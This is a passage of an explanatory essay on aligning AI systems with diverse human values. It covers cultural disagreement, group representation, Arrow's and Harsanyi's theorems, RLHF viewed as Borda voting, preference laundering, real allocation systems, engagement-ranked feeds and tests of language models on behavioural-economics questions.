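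In practice, the people who negotiate may not be the people affected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that when developers train a model on raters' preferences, those preferences may shape how it treats people quite unlike the raters, especially if the model serves many countries. Roles also differ between cultures. An American may expect a financial assistant to keep her affairs private from her parents, while a family that pools its income may think an assistant that hides a daughter's spending is doing its job badly.

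Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply to the worry that people won't agree. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own system, so the pooled family and the private American can use different assistants. Where people don't actually agree, designers could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Where a system seriously harms others, the researchers hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

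The case for separate systems is strong and covers much of what assistants do. Hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because a company with an interest in the answer would be deciding what absent people would have accepted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that the proposal depends on institutions in which people can actually object. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, likewise defends principles that come from fair processes and can vary with context. But *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that agreeing on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. For instance, engineers may train a system badly on a rule that everyone chose fairly.

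### Recording what people care about

Any negotiation needs some way of recording what each side wants. A ranking of options doesn't include anyone's reasons, and slogans such as "family values" may mean almost anything. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for "thick models of value", which place conditions on what counts as a value but leave people free to choose which values they hold. They group the possible conditions under four headings:

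- subject or format: for example, a value must be part of living well, so "acquiring wealth" doesn't qualify if wealth is only a means to something else
- practice: a value or norm must be connected to real situations or to what a community actually does
- fitness: for example, a value such as honesty must remain useful from many people's points of view
- improvement: a new value must correct an error in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should come first

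A budgeting assistant built this way would record both that its user sends $800 a month and that she wants to stand by the people who raised her. If her brother found a good job and her mother fell ill, the assistant could then suggest sending the money to her mother.

In one study, people discussed moral questions with a language model, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. After reflection, they said they cared about things like whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their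 own value didn't win.

The figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the method may have made agreement easier by changing what people said. Someone who believes that God's command settles the question may not think that access to mentors expresses the same value. If the conditions turn obedience into a wish for good advice, the method is biased towards a secular view of what a value is. The study also included only Americans, so it can't show whether people in other countries would find the process fair. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

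### Who speaks for a group?

All these proposals need someone to say what a group values. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that liberals who defend the rights of minority cultures often overlook inequality inside them. Cultures regulate marriage, divorce, inheritance and the home, so a right to preserve a culture may largely protect men's control over women.

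In the 1980s, the French government quietly let immigrant men bring more than one wife into the country. When reporters later interviewed the wives, many said that polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in a crowded French flat. Officials had respected a custom without asking the women it burdened most. Okin concluded that women, especially young women, must take a full part in any negotiation over group rights, because older women often come to enforce the rules themselves.

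Okin's critics replied that she knew too little about the cultures she criticised and treated women who valued their traditions as victims. Azizah al-Hibri, a scholar of Islamic law, objected that Okin spoke about Muslim women without listening to them. This objection is a good reason not to assume that every woman who keeps a custom would rather be free of it. But it also supports Okin's rule about negotiations, because a designer who consults only a council of elders isn't listening to women either.

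A system has an advantage over a government here because it often deals with people one at a time. It can treat a user's culture as a clue to what she may want and then ask her. It shouldn't treat a custom as her consent or let a spokesman give up her rights for her. For the woman whose wages go to her husband, the assistant should take instructions about her money from her and tell her privately what her options are.

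### Money for relatives

The user who sends $800 of her $4,000 a month to her family is an easy case for respecting a user's values. A pluralist thinks the gifts serve a real value, and a relativist who judges by her community's standards finds nothing wrong with them. The gifts violate no basic right, her relatives benefit, and the money is hers. A designer's preference for saving the money doesn't justify stopping her, just as her preference wouldn't justify making the designer support a relative.

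The case changes if the assistant serves a whole household. Suppose a father tells it to send the same $800 to his brother, but $500 comes from his adult daughter's wages. He says that in their culture a family's income belongs to the family. He may be right about the custom, and his daughter may agree with it. The assistant should still ask her where he can't see her answer. If she says yes, it can send the money. If she says no, it should decline to take her $500, but it can still send his $300.

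### Whom should a car spare?

In the Moral Machine survey, respondents from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing higher-status people. Should a carmaker follow that preference in countries where it is strong?

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Under one rule, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rule also forbids setting one victim off against another, but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries in general.

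A carmaker that applied this rule abroad could be accused of imposing German values. But the survey is poor evidence that any country wants its cars to favour executives. Visitors had to choose between executives and homeless people, and homeless people had little say in the preference recorded for their country.

Even an accurately measured preference for sparing high-status people wouldn't be enough to justify following it. A homeless man who learned that cars would swerve towards him to spare an executive would have no reason to accept this, since he bears the risk and gets nothing in return. If sparing a surgeon also saves her patients, that is a reason to count her patients' lives, not her rank, and a car can't reliably identify surgeons. A designer can therefore decline to follow a preference for status anywhere, without first deciding whether moral realism is true.

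Age is more difficult. The commission's rule also forbids sparing a child over an old man, although people in all three of the survey's clusters favoured the young to some extent. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old with 60 years left or a 70-year-old with 15. If it picks at random, the average loss is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 15 = 37.5 years. If it always spares the younger person, the loss is 15 years. Most people are young first and old later, so someone choosing a rule for her whole life might prefer the second. This argument doesn't support sparing executives over homeless people, because people don't normally pass through both positions as they do through youth and old age.

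Someone who is already 70 when the rule takes effect would be put at greater risk by it without ever having had its protection. She may also object that her remaining years matter as much to her as anyone else's do to them. Both the German commission and people who would spare the child have principled answers to this question. Cars in different countries could reasonably follow different rules about age, provided old people had a real say in making them.

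## How should one decision be made from conflicting values?

If old and young people disagree about whom a self-driving car should spare, the car still has to follow one rule. How to choose that rule depends on why they disagree. If the question has a right answer, each person's opinion is evidence, and the designer should combine that evidence well. If their interests or values conflict, the designer has to decide how much each person's wishes count. This resembles the choice between treating one person's odd decision as an error and treating it as a preference, except that the result affects a whole group.

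### When a majority is probably right

Suppose 101 people judge which of two electricity suppliers has fewer power cuts. If each is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. With only three judges, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. Larger groups do better because the share of right answers settles near 60 percent as the group grows and becomes less likely to fall below half.

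The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published this jury theorem in 1785. It works only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

The other premise, independence, rarely holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and ways of thinking. Suppose the published figures on power cuts are misleading 20 percent of the time. Each judge is right 65 percent of the time when the figures are good and 40 percent when they are misleading, which still averages 60 percent. But the majority is now right only about 80 percent of the time, and adding more judges won't help, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the figures are misleading.

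The same 101 people might instead be asked whether a grown son should support his parents before saving for himself. If 60 say yes and 41 say no because they want different kinds of family life, a larger survey would measure the split more precisely, but it wouldn't show that the 41 had made a mistake. The theorem applies only if something makes one answer correct before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this needn't be an objective moral truth, since a society could have settled on a standard earlier. Often the problem is that the question is ambiguous. Voters may not know whether to pick the president who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Likewise, a rater choosing the "better" of two chatbot answers may wonder whether that means better for her or for most people.

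Moral realists can't rely much on the theorem either. People who grew up in the same culture share many influences, and in a slave-owning society the typical person's judgments about slavery may be wrong more often than right.

When interests conflict, a different argument for majority rule is that it disappoints the fewest people. This is a good reason when everyone has the same amount at stake. But if 60 people each gain 1 from a decision and 40 each lose 3, the decision passes despite a net loss of 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, but applying this result requires someone to measure the stakes.

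### Arrow's theorem

Majorities can also contradict themselves. A household has $3,000 to spend on the roof, a debt or a holiday.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Roof | Debt | Holiday |
| Mother | Debt | Holiday | Roof |
| Daughter | Holiday | Roof | Debt |

Two of the three family members prefer the roof to the debt, two prefer the debt to the holiday, and two prefer the holiday to the roof. As a group, their preferences are circular, like those of the customer with three electricity suppliers. Condorcet also discovered that this can happen even when each member's preferences are consistent, as they are here.

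In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He set five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking:

- universal domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have
- ordering: the group ranking is complete and transitive
- the weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (this differs from the axiom of the same name in the lottery experiments, which concerns one person's choices)
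- non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail

Arrow proved that with at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five conditions. The household example shows why in a simple case, where the rule treats the three members alike and the three options alike. Arrow's full proof doesn't assume this equal treatment. Because of independence, every two-to-one split must then have the same kind of result. If the majority's option always wins, the rankings in the table produce a cycle, and if the minority's option always wins, they produce the reverse cycle. If every two-to-one split is a tie, a different set of rankings causes a problem. Say the father ranks roof, debt, holiday; the mother roof, holiday, debt; and the daughter debt, roof, holiday. The roof then ties with the debt, and the debt ties with the holiday. By transitivity, the roof should tie with the holiday,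 yet all three members prefer the roof.

| Condition given up | What then works | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Majority voting, if the options lie on one scale and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite | Suits "how much should we save?" but not the roof, the debt and the holiday |
| Ordering | Ranking options only where everyone agrees | Leaves most conflicts undecided |
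| Weak Pareto | A fixed ranking that someone imposes | Ignores what people want |
| Independence | Most familiar voting methods for three or more options | An option that loses can change which one wins |
| Non-dictatorship | Letting one person decide | The others don't count |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, followers of the political scientist William Riker conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, while others reject some of Arrow's conditions as unreasonable. For most purposes, the best condition to give up seems to be independence, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. But giving it up doesn't leave a single best rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give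 an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each choose a different winner from the same ballots.

### Rights against unanimity

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that even the weak Pareto principle can conflict with a very modest right to decide private matters for oneself. In Sen's example, at most one of two men, Lewd and Prude, will read a scandalous novel, *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd.

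If Lewd may decide about his own reading, "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". If Prude may decide about his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher, which completes a cycle.

Sen concluded that respecting rights may sometimes require giving up Pareto efficiency. Others would keep both principles and limit the preferences the rule has to handle, because the conflict arises only when people have preferences about each other's private lives. Some critics say that Sen misdescribed rights. In their view, Lewd's right means that he may choose whether to read the book, however society ranks the outcomes. This is closer to how people ordinarily think of rights, but if each man does as he likes, Lewd reads the book, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

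A household assistant could face the same problem whenever relatives care about each other's private purchases. The rights-based answer suits such an assistant best, because it leaves a daughter in charge of her own wages but free to make a deal with her father.

### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which contain no information about how much anyone cares. John Harsanyi started from cardinal utilities and reached a much more definite conclusion. His aggregation theorem of 1955 is separate from his argument about choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and has three premises:

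1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.
2. So do the preferences of whoever decides for the group, the planner.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

The premises rule out, for example, multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. Suppose a planner can give Ann and Bob a small box of food each, worth 2 to whoever gets it, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets a large box worth 4. The toss is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to each, so both are indifferent between the two options. A planner who adds utilities is also indifferent, since the total is 4 either way. If she multiplies them, the small boxes score 2 × 2 = 4, while the toss always ends with a score of 4 × 0 = 0,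 so she prefers the small boxes although neither Ann nor Bob does. That breaks the third premise. She could instead multiply what each person expects before the toss, which gives the toss a score of 2 × 2 = 4. But giving the large box directly to Ann scores 0, and so does giving it to Bob. Tossing a coin between two equally good options would then be better than either, which breaks independence.

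The economist Peter Diamond thought that a planner should break independence in this way, because a coin toss gives both people a fair chance. This is a strong objection where people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. Harsanyi's first premise also fails for anyone who stands by Allais's choices. Even if all three premises hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. To count everyone equally, the planner needs a common scale for different people's utilities, and their choices between lotteries don't provide one.

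The three best-known ways of combining utilities can lead to three different choices. In this example, a charity chooses between plans for two neighbourhoods, and a utility of zero means a neighbourhood gets no food.

| Plan | North | South | Sum | Product (Nash welfare) | Worst-off neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

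The sum favours Plan 1, Nash welfare Plan 2, and absolute priority to the worst off Plan 3. (A milder kind of priority gives extra weight to gains for people who have less. If the charity adds the square roots of the utilities, Plan 2 narrowly beats Plan 1, by 4.18 to 4.16.)

Now suppose the charity used the wrong scale for the South, and all the South's figures should be ten times higher. The sums become 20, 36 and 44, so Plan 3 has the highest total. The worst-off neighbourhood gets 10, 6 and 4, so Plan 1 is best by that measure. The products become 100, 180 and 160, so Plan 2 still has the highest product. Nash welfare is therefore attractive when nobody knows how to compare people's scales, though it still needs an agreed zero point. It also gives a score of zero to any plan that leaves someone at zero, however much the plan does for everyone else.

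### Training from human feedback as an election

Developers who train a language model from human feedback usually don't choose any of these rules deliberately. They fit the reward model's scores with the noisy-choice formula, which treats raters who disagree as noisy observers of the same values. If the raters have different values, fitting the scores amounts to taking a vote among them.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on which voting method it is. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting method from the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof is short. At the best fit, the model's predictions for each answer must match the data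 on average, so that

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)])),

where r is the fitted score. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

Suppose a user asks whether to send her family $800 a month. Answer A tells her to send it all, B to send half, and C to send nothing. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

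| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If the developers remove C, A beats B, even though no rater has changed their mind about either. This violates Arrow's independence condition.

The fitted scores would be about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B, when 60 percent do. Later training can make B's advantage much larger, because it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(s × score), where s sets how strongly training favours high scores. If A and B start out equally likely and s is 10, the trained model gives B about 95 percent of the time.

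B's victory is defensible because no rater puts B last, while 40 percent put A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their views. If A's supporters claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average would drop to 40 percent and A would win.

Many developers unknowingly use the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. They do so by first reducing each pair of answers to a majority verdict and discarding the size of the majority, a step that looks like removing noise from the data. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first, which reverses the advice to the user.

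### Near-duplicates and shared scores

The competing answers are whatever a language model happened to generate, and models often generate the same answer in different words. Suppose the model generates four versions of A, and raters are evenly split between any two of them. Each version of A now averages (3 × 50 + 60 + 60)/5 = 54 percent and B averages (4 × 40 + 100)/5 = 52 percent, so the repetition makes A win.

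Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which weights each answer by how different it is from the others. The four versions of A then count roughly as one answer, and B wins again. But someone has to define how different two answers are. "Send the money to your brother" and "send the money to your mother" are close in wording, but the difference may matter a great deal to the family.

Another problem is that real reward models calculate scores from features that answers share, rather than scoring each answer independently. This lets them score answers nobody has rated, but it can also make a model rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. Suppose a reward model measures only length, and raters compare answers of 10, 100 and 101 words. Most prefer both long answers to the short one, but all prefer the 100-word answer to the 101-word answer. The model learns that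 longer is better and gives the 101-word answer the highest score. Real reward models measure far more than length, but researchers have proved that the same failure can occur in richer models. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common in practice, but standard voting rules do follow a unanimous preference when there is one.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but gives little information about how strongly. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B by 0.3 and 40 prefer B to A by 1. If they choose fairly carefully (a β of 20 in the noisy-choice formula), the 60 pick A 99.8 percent of the time, and the data show an almost exact 60–40 split. The data would look the same if the 60 preferred A by 1. But B produces more total welfare in the first case, by 40 to 18, and A produces more in the second, by 60 to 40.

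If each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β is large, the best answer can provide roughly β times as much total welfare as the answer with the highest Borda score, and the worst-case ratio might be as high as some multiple of β². No rule that uses a single comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio below about β/2. The usual loss may be much smaller than in these worst cases. Careful raters make the problem worse because their consistent choices don't reveal how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

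A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the β/2 guarantee. It trains the model without a single score, so that no other way of answering would beat it on average in the raters' comparisons. In the household's cycle, it would recommend the roof, the debt and the holiday each a third of the time. Where one answer beats every other head to head, it always gives that answer. For the user's question that answer is A, so the 40 percent who rank A last get nothing, even though the method has the better guarantee about total welfare.

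A 50–50 split among raters could come from people who don't care or from two equally determined camps. Asking each rater to compare the same pair twice would help distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters will often contradict themselves, while members of the two camps will repeat their answers. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of people there are, and so to optimise Nash welfare or any other measure. How long raters take to choose can also be informative.

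None of this helps if the raters don't represent the people the system will affect. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting raters who resemble those people, as some countries do for citizens' assemblies, or letting those people elect them. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, calculates how large a random sample must be for a decision based on it to suit the whole population too. The required number grows with the variety of policies the system could adopt, because a flexible system can fit the quirks of a small sample. But Arrow's problem remains, and Qiu proves similar impossibility results for decisions based on samples.

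### Which preferences should count?

All these methods take people's preferences as given. Suppose 100 neighbours would each get 1 unit of satisfaction from keeping a family of another religion out of their street, and the family would lose 60. A system that maximises total satisfaction would keep the family out.

Harsanyi, although a utilitarian, refused to count preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require anyone to help another person satisfy a wish to hurt people. The political theorist Robert Goodin named the general practice in his essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished between filtering inputs, which leaves some preferences out of the calculation, and filtering outputs, which forbids some results regardless of the calculation. He also thought public debate makes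 people launder their own preferences, because they have to defend their proposals with reasons other people could accept.

A filter on inputs protects the family by removing the neighbours' 100 units, while a right to rent a home protects them by making those units irrelevant. The right is safer for a machine to apply, because the system doesn't have to identify anyone's motives. A ballot or a click doesn't show whether a neighbour objects to the family's religion or to the noise of their building work. Envy is even harder to identify. People who refuse $20 out of $100 in the ultimatum game may be envious or may be standing up for fairness, and a system needs another normative assumption to distinguish the two.

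But rights don't cover everything. Suppose the council is choosing between two playground sites, and neither would violate anyone's rights. It would still be wrong to count a resident's pleasure at making a disliked group walk further. The system then needs to filter out such preferences before combining the rest, and it should at least ask people for their reasons and publish which kinds of reasons it ignores.

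Some philosophers would go further and exclude all preferences about other people's lives, including kind ones. Ronald Dworkin worried that counting them lets popular people count more than once. If a planner counts both the user's concern for her relatives and their own benefit from her gifts, each dollar they receive counts twice. But it would be odd for an assistant that works for her to ignore her concern altogether. Leaving out such preferences makes more sense when dividing public resources than when helping someone spend her own money.

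Unanimous preferences sometimes need filtering too. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called a unanimous preference spurious when people agree only because their different beliefs and values happen to cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances. Suppose winning is worth 10 to each man, losing −30, and not fighting 0. If each thinks he has an 85 percent chance of winning, he expects the duel to be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 to him. Yet one will win and the other lose, so the total will be −20. A man would need a better than 75 percent chance of winning for the duel to be worthwhile, and their chances can't both be that high.

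The same problem undermines Harsanyi's theorem when people disagree about probabilities. A planner who uses one set of probabilities can't always respect unanimous preferences that people formed using different sets. It seems right to relax the Pareto principle here, since at least one of the men is mistaken about a fact. Unanimity is much harder to dismiss when everyone knows what each option will bring. An assistant that manages a couple's savings could apply this by asking both partners why they want an investment. If he expects interest rates to rise and she expects them to fall, it should point out the disagreement before investing.

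### Systems built from people's judgments

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried such methods on a real allocation problem at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. The charity has to decide which organisation gets each donation. The researchers invited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build their own models of how to decide, by comparing pairs of possible recipients or writing rules about factors such as distance, poverty and the date of the last delivery. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a list of recommendations.

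Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and the researchers report that the process improved both the fairness of the allocations and people's sense that the procedure was fair. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. But there were few participants, and they already cared about the charity. To decide how much each group should count, the researchers asked the participants, who on average gave the charity's staff the most weight and donors the least. That is a reasonable procedure, but it requires first deciding who should vote on the weights.

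Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). An exchange serves patients whose willing donors have unsuitable kidneys, matching each patient with another patient's donor. Often several sets of matches allow the same number of transplants, and a program has to pick one. The researchers asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, estimated a weight for each type of patient, and used the weights to break these ties. In simulations, the program arranged as many transplants as before, but patients with low weights were less likely to get one.

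Using public opinion only to break ties limits the harm it can do, because no life is lost to satisfy a preference about who deserves saving. The tie-breaking rule still matters to a 70-year-old who loses every tie. Respondents' choices also mix values with factual beliefs. A respondent who ranks heavy drinkers lower may think they deserve a transplant less, or may expect their transplants to fail more often. Doctors could check the second belief, and the program shouldn't use it if it is false. Conitzer and colleagues mention that the respondents came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they weren't necessarily representative of patients or the public.

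The largest attempt, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), used the answers of about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model of each visitor's preferences and averaged the models into one. When a self-driving car faces a new dilemma, the system predicts how the visitors would vote and picks the winner. Under the researchers' assumptions, the Borda rule and several other voting rules all choose the same option, the one with the highest average score.

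This convenience comes from treating visitors' views as scattered around a common average, as the noise model does. That approach wouldn't resolve a real conflict between a group that wants cars to spare the young and one that wants them to ignore age. The system also relies on the survey's unrepresentative sample and forced choices. It usefully shows that a program can turn millions of judgments into quick decisions, but that is a poor reason to let a car act on them. The food charity's system drew on far fewer people, but it has a better claim to legitimacy because they knew what they were deciding and would live with the result.

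### One rule or many?

Sometimes the designer can avoid combining people's values. Suppose a country's North and South have equal populations, 60 percent of northerners prefer A, and 60 percent of southerners prefer B. A single national rule gives half the population what it wants, separate regional rules satisfy 60 percent, and a personal setting satisfies everyone. Regional rules help so little because most of the disagreement is within regions, just as most differences in patience, risk taking and trust are within countries.

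Halpern and colleagues describe systems that provide variety by training a separate reward model for each group of raters, presenting several views side by side, or estimating each user's preferences from a few of her choices. A system could also pick one of the views at random, which preserves variety across many conversations but could give the same user contradictory advice on different days.

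For a question like how much to send to one's family, personal settings are better than a vote. The user bears most of the cost, and a stranger's opinion gives her no reason to send more or less. The main risk is that a system that learns her views will only repeat them to her. To reduce that risk, the system can show her the best case for another view when she asks for advice, and then carry out whatever she decides.

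A car at a crossing is different, because the pedestrian didn't choose its settings. If each owner could set how much a stranger's life counts, the pedestrian's safety would depend on whose car she met. Common rules are also better when people need to predict what a system will do, or when several people have a claim on the same kidney or box of food. Such rules can come from standards fitted to a system's role.

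Local rules are most useful between these extremes, where a decision affects a whole community but few people outside it. A town's food charity can give more weight to poverty than to distance even if the next town does the opposite. It should still protect local minorities, who can lose every vote under a local rule as well as a national one. If 60 percent of a town always favours the same neighbourhood, majority voting will send every food box there. The charity could instead maximise Nash welfare, which falls to zero if any neighbourhood gets nothing, or guarantee each neighbourhood a share before counting votes.

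## How do present AI systems treat biases and cultural values?

The food charity in Pittsburgh asked people how it should make decisions, but most systems people use every day learn from what users click on or which answers paid raters prefer. Their makers then add written rules, and the law imposes a few more.

### Feeds that learn from impulse

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a website picks for each user. Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning any user action the company can count, such as clicking, replying or watching to the end. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. The program multiplied the predicted chance of each action by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

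Suppose the user of the budgeting assistant also has a Twitter account. She has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes, weighted at 0.5, and replies, weighted at 13.5, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.12. She has a 2 percent chance of liking an infuriating political post and a 3 percent chance of replying to it, so that post scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.42. The political post ranks higher, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

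In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that designers are wrong to assume that users' behaviour shows what they rationally prefer. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow shows that the site recommends. A program trained only on what they stream would miss their interest in highbrow films. The problem is worse for actions that people take quickly. In an audit of Facebook, an algorithm trained on what people read in their newsfeeds was more biased against outsiders than one trained on whom they had added as friends, a decision people think about for longer. Morewedge and colleagues don't attribute all of this to greed, since non-profit organisations and governments make the same mistake.

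A company that wanted to please its users could still fail to do so. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that tries to maximise its users' welfare but observes only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive side, which wants the next post, and a reflective side, which cares whether the visit was worth the time.

In a simplified version, the user opens an app to see news from her friends. On reflection, the first post is worth 6 to her, and each later one is worth −1 because she would rather have spent the time elsewhere. After each post, she continues to the next on impulse with probability p, so she sees p/(1 − p) later posts on average.

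| Chance that impulse carries her on | Posts per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10 | −3 |

As the company makes its posts more tempting, its engagement numbers improve, but her visits become nearly worthless to her. At 90 percent, a visit would leave her worse off, so she deletes the app and her engagement drops from 6.7 posts to none. The full model also produces long sessions that benefit users little, and users who suddenly quit. But if the company made the first post more useful, she might open the app more often and be better off. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether engagement and welfare rise together depends on which features of the content change, and total viewing time doesn't reveal that.

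### Do people want what the feed gives them?

In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate posts that the engagement algorithm had picked for them and posts from a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Anger attracts replies in politics, and 62 percent of the political posts that the algorithm had picked expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones.

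Experiments in which people stop using a platform also suggest that people use it more than they want to. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study that paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants reported feeling better, and afterwards used Facebook 22 percent less than before. The site hadn't changed, so habit probably explains part of their earlier use.

People can also regret using social media because they feel they have to stay while their friends do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American university students would have to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed, but would pay about $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave. A student in that position dislikes a situation she can't change alone. Staying isn't a mistake, and an assistant that blocked the app for her own good would leave her worse off.

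Switching every feed to chronological order wouldn't solve the problem either. In 2020, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent less time on the sites but saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but may also have given people more posts from their own side.

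A better feed would therefore need several kinds of evidence. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining behavioural data with surveys and observing users over more than one session. They don't want surveys to replace behavioural data entirely, because people often can't explain why they prefer one thing to another. A company that combines the two still has to decide how much weight to give each. If a user saves documentaries but watches cooking contests every night after work, the documentaries aren't obviously a better guide to what she wants, because she may be tired and need an hour of cooking contests.

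### How language models answer questions about risk

Language models learn from human-written text, and then usually from people's ratings of their answers, so they could pick up human biases at either stage. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on classic psychology questions. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The study separated questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer given the evidence, from questions about preferences, which it judged against expected utility theory.

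Most people answer one preference question differently depending on whether it describes the same money as a gain or a loss. In the first version, someone has received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she has received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both times, the sure option leaves her with $1,500 and the gamble leaves her with either $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

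The results for two of the families show how the two kinds of question came apart:

| Test | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference questions answered as most people do (out of 6) | Claude 2: 1 | Claude 3 Haiku: 3 | Claude 3 Opus: 4 |
| Belief questions answered rationally (out of 10) | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 10 |

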